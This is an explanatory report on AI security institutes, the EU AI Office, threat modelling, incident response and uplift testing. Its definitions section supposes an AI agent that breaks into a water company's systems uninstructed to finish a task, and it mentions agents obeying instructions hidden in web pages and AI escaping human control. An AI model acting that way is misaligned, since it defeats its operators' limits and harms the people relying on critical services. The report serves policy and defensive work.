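# National AI Security Institutes and the EU AI Office: Threat Modelling and Advice on AI Incident Response

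## The institutes, the AI Office and the terms used

Artificial intelligence (AI) security institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise officials about the risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. The United States has a counterpart, and a May 2026 account in The Indian Express listed similar bodies in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. These institutes usually cannot give companies orders. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, does some of the same technical work but also enforces a law, the AI Act.

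A government facing an AI emergency needs warning early enough to act on, an analysis prepared beforehand of what could happen next, and technical advice it can trust from people who do not work for the company whose model is causing the emergency. Such independent advice was scarce when the institutes began. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

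### The terms, in one example

Suppose officials fear that a criminal gang will use an AI model to break into a water company's computers, stop the pumps and demand a ransom.

A *threat model* is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with what resources, and where someone could stop it. For the water company, an analyst would write down the gang's size, skill and money, and then the steps of the attack. The gang has to find a flaw in the company's software, get into the office network, cross from there to the machines that run the pumps, and shut the pumps down before an engineer notices. Each step is also a place to stop the attack. The AI model might refuse to help find the flaw, or the company might already have repaired it. The pumps might also run on a separate network that the gang can't reach from the office.

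A *risk model* is a threat model with estimated probabilities and sizes of harm attached. As an invented example, suppose twenty gangs try this each year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success costs £50 million. The expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × £50 million, or £10 million a year. If a new AI model raises the success rate to three in a hundred, the expected loss triples to £30 million. *Uplift* is the increase in a gang's ability from using the model. In real cases the success rate is often poorly known, and an official who sees only the £30 million may not realise how much it depends on a guess.

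*Incident response* means detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a particular event. For example, if the pumps stop one night, engineers notice, cut the network off from the outside, find out how the gang got in, and restart the pumps. The US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) use slightly different stages in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026): prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

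*Emergency planning* happens months earlier, when officials decide who will act, with which powers and resources, and what will trigger action. They settle, for example, who sends the water tankers, who telephones the AI developer, and whether anyone can make the developer close the gang's account. An *escalation threshold* is a condition, fixed in advance, that moves an event from routine handling to crisis handling, such as fifty thousand homes without water or a second water company in trouble the same week. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the American government's AI Action Plan, which calls for this kind of planning so that a failure of AI systems does as little damage as possible to critical services.

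If the gang gets into the office network but never reaches the pumps, the event is a *near miss*, meaning that it could have become an incident but did not. A *serious incident* is the AI Act's term for an event that leads to certain listed harms, including death and disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents must be reported to the authorities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes *incident reporting*, a formal notification to a designated body, from *information sharing*, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

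An incident can also happen without a criminal. An AI developer might be testing an agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, when the agent breaks into the water company without being told to, because doing so helps it finish its task. NIST, NSA and CISA call this a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. One event can be both, as the break-in at the water company would be.

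A control incident must be uninstructed, so the gang's attack is not one, however much of the work the AI model did. The same holds if the gang hid instructions in a web page and somebody else's agent obeyed them. Responders need the police to deal with a gang, but when an agent acts uninstructed they first need the developer, who can switch it off. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. A control incident that the developer ends in ten minutes is much less serious, though it may be a warning.

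### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute (UK AISI) goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Indian Express, Sunak later recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. That November he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park.

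The founding paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, a more modest aim than preventing harm. The institute was to test models, do its own research and share what it learned, so that ministers would hear of dangerous capabilities before anyone used them. The government hoped the tests would give early warning of some of the worst risks. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

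On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The 2023 paper had already put both safety and security in scope, so the change is clearer in the lists of topics. In 2023 the planned tests covered misuse, weak safeguards, loss of control and a broad group of societal harms, including biased answers, discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to democracy. The institute now lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as people intend), control, autonomy, influence on people's views, and the resilience of society. Manipulation is still covered, but bias, discrimination and privacy are no longer listed. The institute offers the list as a set of examples, so the omission suggests its priorities but doesn't prove that it has banned work on those topics.

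The new name came with a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed the prospect of the institute examining AI models' security weaknesses. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the models for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry. Her concern has some basis, since the institute itself describes close collaborations with AI companies that give it privileged access to their methods. It also depends on the companies for access to their models, because it cannot demand it. So far this closeness does not seem to have softened its findings. The Indian Express reports that the institute has found major safety gaps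 in every leading model it has tested.

According to that account, the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. But the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The £360 million must be a total over several years, since the institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. Most recently, on 24 October, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, nearly two years of funding at the current rate (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

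### The American centre

The American body has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as the non-profit SSTI reported, made it the industry's main point of contact with the government. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order in late September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order for now defines the new term as the same technologies that the old one covered.

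The American centre's tasks partly overlap with those of the British institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also lists assessing foreign systems and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The centre therefore has a stake in how Europe regulates when it advises European officials.

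The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politics will bias or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

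The centre has stopped publishing reports on how particular models perform, but it still publishes guidance. ABC News also reported that it has stopped publishing its research, which slightly overstates the change. The centre helped write the October practices on incident response, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft advice about how to measure uplift. Other governments can therefore still use the centre's methods, but they learn less from it about any given model.

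### The AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets stricter rules for uses that could do serious harm, and requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. It also has rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of work and be built into other companies' products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The law distinguishes a model from an *AI system*, which is the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications.

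Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. The most capable models are classed as *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, and their providers must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's list of these harms, which includes cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI systems escaping human control, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. If the gang at the water company used one of these models, its provider should already have considered that kind of cyberattack.

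The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 to supervise these models. The Office has wider duties than either institute. Its six units, listed on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, include ones for robotics, health and promoting innovation, and only one deals with AI safety. In a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

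Newer counts are much the same. In August 2026 a Commission official gave a total of about 145 in Dagens PS's Swedish news story *EU blir världens AI-polis*, and a researcher estimated in the same story that about 35 people were working on the most powerful models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports an "additional 38 people", but this is so close to the other counts of the safety unit that it probably describes the unit's existing staff. Growth has been slow, since the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported in May 2024 that more than 140 staff were planned for the Office's first day. The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that drew on Politico. The Commission's page gives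 no budget for the Office to compare with the British and American ones.

### Advising and compelling

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and punish false answers, whereas a research body can only ask for information. The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each request must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test the model itself.

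Companies have no legal duty to cooperate with the UK AISI, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. CAISI is in the same position. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the model in question only days before, and its head had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Yet the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributed the outcome to a contest among people with influence over the president.

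Lack of legal power does not explain that result, because the British institute also lacks it yet appears to have more influence. Transformer pointed to its money and staff, its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI. Companies listen to the institute too. OpenAI and Anthropic listed weaknesses that it had found in their newest models, but none found by the American centre. An adviser's influence depends on being right and having access to decision-makers, and a change of minister can quickly end it.

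A regulator's powers last longer, but it needs people who can judge the answers it compels. The AI Office's safety unit has some 40 people to supervise the most capable models, while the UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no rules to enforce. The researcher in Dagens PS thought the AI Office would probably need more than 150 people for this work. Pay is a large part of the difficulty, because the EU's rigid salary scales compete badly with AI companies. The UK AISI has a milder version of this problem. Staff below its senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down far more to join.

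## Which powers belong to the Union and which to the member states

The AI Office has only the powers that the member states agreed to give the Union. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and an ordinary law like the AI Act can't override a treaty. The AI Act is mainly a product law, based largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for what companies sell across the single market. A company that offers an AI model in Europe therefore answers to the Union for that model, but if somebody uses it to attack a power station, the police, soldiers and intelligence analysts who respond will work for a national government.

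### What the national security exception covers

Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains two rules about national security. One, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, prevents the Act from affecting "the competences of the Member States concerning national security", so a government keeps its existing powers to protect the country. The other exempts AI systems from the Act if people sell or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

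The word "exclusively" keeps the national security exemption narrow. A French intelligence service can build a program for sorting intercepted messages without complying with the Act, but if the police use the same program to investigate burglaries, the Act applies. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou pointed out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a developer who wants to sell to both may have to make two versions. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude stay under the Act even if a terrorist uses one, because millions of people use them for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

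The limits of the states' own powers are harder to define. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on laws that made telephone and internet companies keep customers' data for the security services (*La Quadrature du Net*). It held that the national security exception covers only what a state does by itself. When a state orders private companies to do something in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies and the Court can review the order. The AI Act's exemption extends to private firms, so Vogiatzoglou thought it arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act.

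Private companies run the most capable AI models, so a government that wanted one switched off would have to order a company to do it. If the Court applied its 2020 reasoning, it could review that order under EU law even if the government cited national security, though the government might still win.

It is also unclear which emergencies count as matters of national security. The Court's definition covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. EU law describes *public* security, which the Union helps to regulate, in much the same terms, including threats to essential public services and the survival of the population. According to the Court, a threat to national security differs from a threat to public security in its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances. Verfassungsblog interprets this as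 partly a difference in timing, with national security threats being severe and present or foreseeable, and public security threats being general and permanent.

In the water company example, a gang that stops the pumps for a ransom commits a crime and endangers public security. If the gang works for a hostile state and cuts off three cities, most governments would call the attack a matter of national security. The two attacks could look identical to the engineers for the first hours.

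### Who supervises the model and who supervises the product

The AI Act divides powers mainly by whether they concern models or the products that companies build with them. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Article 64 also gives the Office the job of developing the Union's expertise in AI. The member states supervise most AI systems. Under Article 70, each state must have at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify AI products, and at least one *market surveillance authority*, which polices the products themselves. Article 74 links market surveillance of AI to the EU's general system of product inspection, which also covers toys and lifts. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can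 examine a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties.

A strict division between supervising models and supervising systems would have worked badly for chatbots. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, but the AI Office would have supervised the models while up to 27 national authorities supervised the chatbot. The original Article 75 therefore let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but it did not expressly exclude the national authorities.

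In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the article. Since 27 July the AI Office has been "exclusively competent" for these systems. The rule now also applies when the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group, so a developer can't change its supervisor by moving the system to a subsidiary. The Office also became responsible for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union.

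| Example | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot that the model's developer, or another company in its group, builds on the model | AI Office |
| An AI assistant inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A travel-booking agent that an unrelated start-up builds on the same model | National authority |
| An insurer's use of another company's chatbot | National authority |
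| An AI safety control for a water or electricity network | National authority, even if one company made both the control and its model |
| AI that the EU's own institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| A system that an intelligence service uses exclusively for national security | Outside the Act |

The row on water and electricity comes from a list of exceptions in the new Article 75. National authorities continue to supervise AI systems in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, as well as systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions, and systems for the courts. They also keep critical infrastructure (point 2 of the Act's Annex III). Lawmakers made these exceptions because specialised national supervisors already watch many of these fields. As a result, the states supervise several of the systems whose failure would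 hurt people fastest, while the AI Office supervises the models that may run inside them. The Omnibus also postponed the detailed requirements for AI in critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027.

National authorities have a role in the AI Office's own cases. Before the Office restricts or withdraws a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority, but it doesn't need the authority's consent. National authorities must help with inspections and may carry them out on the Office's behalf. If a company blocks the inspectors, the national authority must help them, calling the police if necessary, because the AI Office has no police of its own. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter a building, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but only the Court of Justice can decide whether the Office's decision was lawful.

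A national authority that suspects a company that the AI Office supervises of breaking the law can ask the Office to act. It sends a reasoned request, with the facts and the rules it thinks the company broke, through its country's *single point of contact*, the body each state names to deal with Brussels and the other states. The Office must reply without undue delay and within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it won't. Four months is tolerable for a complaint about unlabelled deepfakes, but in an emergency everybody would have to rely on the Office moving much faster. It may do so on its own initiative, even before it opens a formal investigation.

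### How many states have an authority

The states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight single points of contact on the European Commission's list of 27 countries. The Commission marked three of the eight, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. On 17 June the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, counted nine states with both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority.

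By November sixteen states were still late and eleven had finished. Ten of the late states had made provisional decisions, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named nobody, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek report that drew on Politico. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the late states. Requests to the AI Office have to come from a market surveillance authority, so those six countries have nobody who can make one. Their ministers can still contact the Office informally, but the four-month limit wouldn't apply to its answer.

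The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, citing delays in setting up national authorities as one of its reasons. Estonia has blamed part of its own delay on the Union's decision to amend those rules. Its justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, said parliament could take the necessary decisions at the start of its next term, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*.

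CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a law firm article, gives a much larger count and maintains that the states did comply. The figure probably includes every existing product inspectorate that might come across AI in its own field. Both counts can be right if a country has dozens of inspectorates but hasn't yet decided which will lead on AI. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an academic survey from a week before the 2025 deadline, suggests a similar pattern. In the draft plans it examined, governments kept the notifying work in one place and spread market surveillance across many authorities.

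Member states have chosen different kinds of bodies as their contact points. Italy named its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer rights centre, and Luxembourg its data protection commission, while Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose communications regulators. An AI Office official with an urgent warning about a model's hacking abilities would therefore reach cyber specialists in Rome but consumer protection staff in Riga. The Latvian staff can pass the warning to colleagues who know about hacking, but they need to have identified those colleagues beforehand.

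### What the national bodies do

France has the clearest example of an AI security institute in a member state. In January 2025, the government set up INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, by joining up existing organisations rather than creating a new agency. These include the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria. INESIA tests AI models and advises the government, but it has no power to enforce the AI Act. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. France plans to have other bodies enforce the Act, coordinated by the economy ministry's consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate.

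The Spanish government founded a regulator, AESIA (the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI), in 2023, before the Union had adopted the AI Act. AESIA belongs to the ministry for digital transformation. It inspects companies, can penalise them, and gives guidance on how to comply. Its role is enforcement, although its name resembles those of the British and French institutes. It mainly deals with the AI systems that companies and public bodies use in Spain.

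Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways and comes under the economics ministry. CMS described a draft law that made it the main market surveillance authority alongside many others. It is also the country's single point of contact, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*. The choice could help in an emergency because the agency already knows the operators of the power grid. But responding to an AI-assisted attack on the grid would also require the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office, which tests and advises on the security of AI systems and answers to the interior ministry.

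The Dutch arrangement also centres on two bodies. In November 2024 the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the government to let them coordinate supervision jointly, with specialist regulators handling their own sectors. Both enforce the law, but the data protection authority is independent of ministers and the inspectorate is part of the economic affairs ministry.

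Ireland divided enforcement among its existing regulators, and the Commission lists the minister for enterprise, tourism and employment as Ireland's contact point. In February 2026 the government published plans for an AI Office of Ireland, an independent body under that minister's department, to coordinate the regulators. It would not be a branch of the EU's AI Office. Ireland matters more in this system than its size suggests because several American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have their European companies there. When the AI Office asks a provider of an AI system for information, it must send a copy of the request to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

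Italy comes closest to combining enforcement with security. Its national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister, is also a market surveillance authority for AI. The people who check whether a company follows the AI Act therefore work in the same agency as those who respond to cyberattacks, which saves a little time in a crisis. It could also make companies more careful about what they tell the agency when they need its help, since it can fine them.

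### The AI Board

The Union and the member states meet in the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Every member state sends a representative, one of them chairs the Board, and the AI Office serves as its secretariat. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as observers. According to the European Commission, the Board coordinates the national authorities, gathers their technical experience, advises on guidelines and draft rules, and has sub-groups for particular subjects.

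It has no power over companies. Its influence is greatest where the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion, for instance when judging whether a code of practice (a set of voluntary commitments for AI developers) satisfies the Act. This gives the states a say in how the Commission applies the rules on models, although they can't veto the result.

The Board was not designed for emergencies. It met on 20 March, 11 June, 17 September and 18 November 2026, the last being its tenth meeting in a little over two years. It therefore had no full meeting for fourteen weeks in the summer, when a series of incidents with runaway AI agents alarmed European leaders, although sub-groups and officials can confer between meetings. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), for 24 March 2025, give an idea of its usual business. Representatives of 26 member states met from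 10:00 to 16:45, beginning with a round of reports on how each country planned to organise its authorities.

The states also failed to agree on how to move the Board from a rotating chair to an elected one, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*. Rotating the chair every six months shares the work fairly, but a new chair could take over in the middle of a crisis.

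### Brussels or the security services

Estonia's government is asking for more central supervision despite its own delay. Pakosta told ERR News that oversight at EU level would be the best solution, and that Estonia and the Finnish prime minister were leading efforts on the question. At the leaders' summit in Dublin on 13 November, Estonia and Finland pressed for a new EU arrangement for AI risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

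Their case is easy to understand from a small state such as Estonia. Few people can test the most capable models, and the AI Office has struggled to hire about 40 for its safety unit. If all 27 states built a unit of that size, they would need 1,080 people. They would also duplicate most of one another's tests, because a model that can find flaws in a Portuguese water company's software can find them in an Estonian company's. A single team can test the model once, and the developer then has to answer only one set of officials in an emergency. Countries without specialists can already call on the AI Act's panel of independent scientific experts, and the Omnibus aligned the fees they may have to pay with what the Commission pays.

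The argument depends on the AI Office having enough staff, which the new law does not guarantee. The amended Article 64 requires the Union to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office must still obtain its funding through the ordinary budget negotiations. If the member states stop building their own teams and the Office's team stays small, Europe as a whole could end up with less expertise than before.

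One argument for keeping expertise near the national security services is that a threat model needs information about attackers as well as about AI models. Testers can find out whether an AI model helps people break into a water company's pump controls, but not which gangs are trying or that one of them recently recruited an engineer from the company. Intelligence services and police forces collect this information, and they are reluctant to send it to an office that works with 27 governments. An analyst who works beside them can combine it with the test results. The British institute's experience supports this argument, since Transformer counted the institute's work with the National Cyber Security Centre among the reasons for the institute's influence.

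Secrecy also has drawbacks. If each security service kept its test results to itself, one country might know about a dangerous ability for months while its neighbours remained exposed. Civil society groups also fear that governments will abuse the national security label to escape the AI Act's protections, for instance in border control, and Verfassungsblog cited the scandal over Pegasus, a spyware program, as a bad precedent.

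The case for Union powers and the case for national powers rest on different kinds of knowledge, so the two can be combined. A model's capabilities are the same in every country and expensive to assess, so there is good reason to test them centrally. Working out who might misuse a model, or which waterworks has an old control system, requires local knowledge that is often secret. The law already points towards this split, with the Union responsible for models and the member states for critical infrastructure. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office borrow experts and investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree. The weak point is information sharing between the two levels. National analysts need to learn what the AI Office found in its tests, and the Office needs at least an outline of what the security services fear.

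### An emergency in one country

Suppose the gang from the earlier example uses an American developer's chatbot to attack a water company in Belgium, leaving 200,000 people without water. The developer's European company is in Dublin.

Belgian police look for the gang, and the national cyber response team helps the company regain control of its computers. Belgian authorities also organise the water tankers and decide whether the incident is a matter of national security. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for the model and the chatbot because the same company made both. If the water company had an AI safety control on its pumps, a Belgian market surveillance authority would supervise it, but Belgium had not named one as of November 2026.

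The Belgian government may want the developer to close the gang's accounts within the hour, and a cooperative developer would probably do so after a telephone call. If the developer refuses, or if the only remedy is to switch off the chatbot throughout Belgium, the law is uncertain. The AI Act gives the decision about the chatbot to the AI Office, and Article 75 makes no exception for emergencies. Belgium could turn to its own national security law, which Article 2(3) leaves intact. The developer could reply that a ransom attack threatens only public security, and that under *La Quadrature du Net* EU law applies to orders given to private companies. A court might take months to settle this, long after the water supply had been restored.

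Information could also fail to reach the authorities that need it. If the chatbot counted as a high-risk system, its provider would have to report a serious incident to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant details to the authority of the country where the provider is based, in this case Ireland. The provision does not require the Office to send the same details to Belgium, although it may consult the Belgians and should do so. The Office may use information it collects under its new investigative powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. It is unclear whether those purposes would cover giving a file to an intelligence service that is hunting the attackers.

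If the gang had used a hacking assistant that an unrelated start-up had built on the same model, the danger would be the same, but national authorities would supervise the assistant and the AI Office would supervise only the model. Belgian officials would need to know, on the first night, who owned the assistant and whose model it ran on. The water company's engineers are unlikely to know either, and the developer may be the only one who can tell the officials quickly.

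## How a national institute builds a threat model

The British institute (UK AISI) tests AI models itself and learns about attackers from the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the police. Its publications, job adverts and contracts give a fairly full picture of how it combines its test results with this information in a threat model.

Analysts start by choosing a harm and working out who might cause it. They break the attack into stages and look for one where most attackers fail today but an AI model could help them succeed. Then they design a test for that stage, use the results to estimate uplift, compare the estimate with a threshold and brief officials. They have to repeat the process often because a new AI model can make earlier estimates wrong.

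### Choosing the harm and the attackers

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science that people could misuse, crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and influence over what people think and do. The government released the agenda in May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The institute gives priority to harms that are severe and widespread or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. It considers its full methods too sensitive to publish, and the agenda omits details of the scientific work, so most public examples concern cybercrime and fraud.

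Each team at the AI Security Institute works with officials who know the attackers. The cyber team chooses its scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the crime team works with the Home Office, the police and the security agencies. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the crime team asks what AI adds to criminals' methods today and what it could add later. The team also studies anonymised records of how people use AI models, which can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to test for.

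No institute can study every possible attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the Paris research organisation SaferAI, sorts cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, and its example lists produce 560 combinations. The researchers removed implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military system, and favoured attacks that are already common. They also kept a few that AI might make possible for the first time, since a list drawn only from past attacks would miss them. They ended up with nine scenarios for their companion study of cybercrime and espionage.

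Some of the harms a national institute models have no attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities for its Societal Resilience team, which began work in 2025. One is fraud and crime. The others are overreliance on AI in critical services such as energy grids, emotional dependence on chatbots, and financial instability caused by AI agents that react to one another. To assess the risk of grid control rooms following bad advice from an AI system, analysts need to know how many control rooms use the system and what would happen if all of them received the same bad advice on the same day. The team therefore collects data on where people use AI, including unapproved uses, and bases its risk assessments for the government on that data.

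### Finding the bottleneck

In this invented case, gangs attack medium-sized British manufacturers with ransomware, software that locks a company's files until the company pays. They make 200 attempts a year, and each success costs £5 million in ransom, repairs and lost production. To succeed, a gang has to get through four stages. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a gang gets through that stage, given that it got through the earlier ones.

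| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into one employee's computer | 50% | 50% | Records of past attacks |
| Take over an administrator's account | 10% | 40% | Tests of the AI model, interpreted by experts |
| Destroy the backups | 25% | 25% | Surveys of how companies store copies |
| Lock the files before staff react | 40% | 40% | Records of past attacks |
| **Whole attack** | **0.5%** | **2%** | The four stages multiplied together |

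Getting the administrator's account is the bottleneck, because nine gangs in ten fail there. If an AI model raises their chance from 10% to 40%, the success rate of the whole attack quadruples. Help with the first stage would matter much less, because even if AI-written emails got every gang into an employee's computer, the overall rate would only double, to 1%. Destroying the backups is also difficult, but no AI model can delete copies that a company keeps on disks in a locked cupboard.

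UK AISI looks for stages like taking over the administrator's account. Its cyber team tries to identify the abilities most likely to be bottlenecks, and its crime team breaks each crime into the activities its success depends on. Analysts must also decide how finely to divide an attack. Murray and colleagues explain that narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but each division can leave out a route. In the ransomware case, a gang might skip the hacking by buying an administrator's password from a former employee. An expert who estimates the chance of taking over the account by any means will probably allow for this, but one who estimates only the chance of finding a software flaw will not.

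### Testing the stage

The tests that take the least effort run automatically. By 2025 the institute had more than 80 for cyber skills, and the hardest tasks required roughly a professional's skill. The institute can run these tests before a company releases a model, but they often understate the model's abilities. Cyber and AI specialists therefore also work with the model by hand to find out how far a skilled attacker could get with it and how little help it needs. The institute can test several stages of an attack in a row on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, counts these ranges as progress because they are closer to real attacks.

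Researchers need human volunteers to measure uplift directly. An *uplift study* gives one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compares how well they do. For the ransomware case, researchers could ask 80 computing students to take over an administrator's account on an imitation network. If 4 of the 40 students with only the internet succeed, and 16 of the 40 with the AI model, their success rates are the 10% and 40% in the table. But students are not criminals, and the imitation network may have no security staff watching for intruders.

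These studies are also slow and expensive. In August 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute, sought a supplier for chemistry and biology tests, including support for an uplift study. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) valued the work at £950,000 over twelve months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are still uncommon.

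The institute took a cheaper approach to fraud. Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with police and policy experts on tests for romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives, which they describe in *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*. The criminals they imagined were a person without technical skills, a person with them, and an organised group. Each test was a long conversation, since a real fraudster would ask an AI model for help many times. The researchers then graded whether a criminal could use the model's answers directly, and whether the answers were better than the results of a basic web search.

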